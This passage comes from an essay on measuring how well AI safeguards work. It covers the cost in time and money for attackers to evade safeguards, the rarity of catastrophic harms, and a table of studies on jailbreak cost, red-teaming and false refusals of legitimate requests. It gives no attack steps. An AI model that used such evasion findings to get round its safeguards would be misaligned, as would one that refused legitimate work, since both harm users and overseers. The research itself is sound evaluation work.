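Expert time is also hard to price because attackers' skills vary so much. Researchers can report hours and money separately so that readers can apply their own rates. Some routes, such as buying a stolen identity, are illegal to test, and Clymer and colleagues would rely on expert judgement for those.

The worst harms are too rare for researchers to judge safeguards by counting them. If ten years pass without a catastrophic attack, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year. Researchers couldn't tell from that record whether safeguards had halved a risk of 0.1 a year. They have to measure earlier steps, such as whether testers can complete parts of a project, and then estimate how those steps affect the final risk.

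### The closest published studies

Several studies cover parts of the protocol.

| Study | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | A method for turning evasion time into risk | Real data, costs to legitimate users |
| Timm and colleagues | Dollar cost of finding a jailbreak | Attackers' working time, accuracy of the answers, legitimate users |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Hours of red-teaming and refusals of real traffic | Matched tasks, an unrestricted model |
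| Russinovich and colleagues | The same tasks with an unrestricted model alone and with a guarded model's help | Attackers' costs, legitimate users |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of matched controls blocked to stop split tasks | Money and time, the outside option |
| Zhang and colleagues | False refusals and prevented harm on similar sets of requests | Attackers' effort, the value of π, the outside option |

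Clymer and colleagues come closest to measuring the attacker's cost, but they call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Sun and colleagues use the legitimate requests that best match harmful ones, but they count blocked requests without measuring what each one costs the user.

Anthropic could probably fill many of these gaps soonest. It already runs the same model in two versions, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards, and has published the difference in their performance on ordinary work. If it also gave testers matched harmful tasks on both versions, with the same budget and an unrestricted model for comparison, it could calculate a cost ratio for Fable's additional safeguards. Mythos also has some safeguards, so the ratio wouldn't reflect the effect of those that both versions share.
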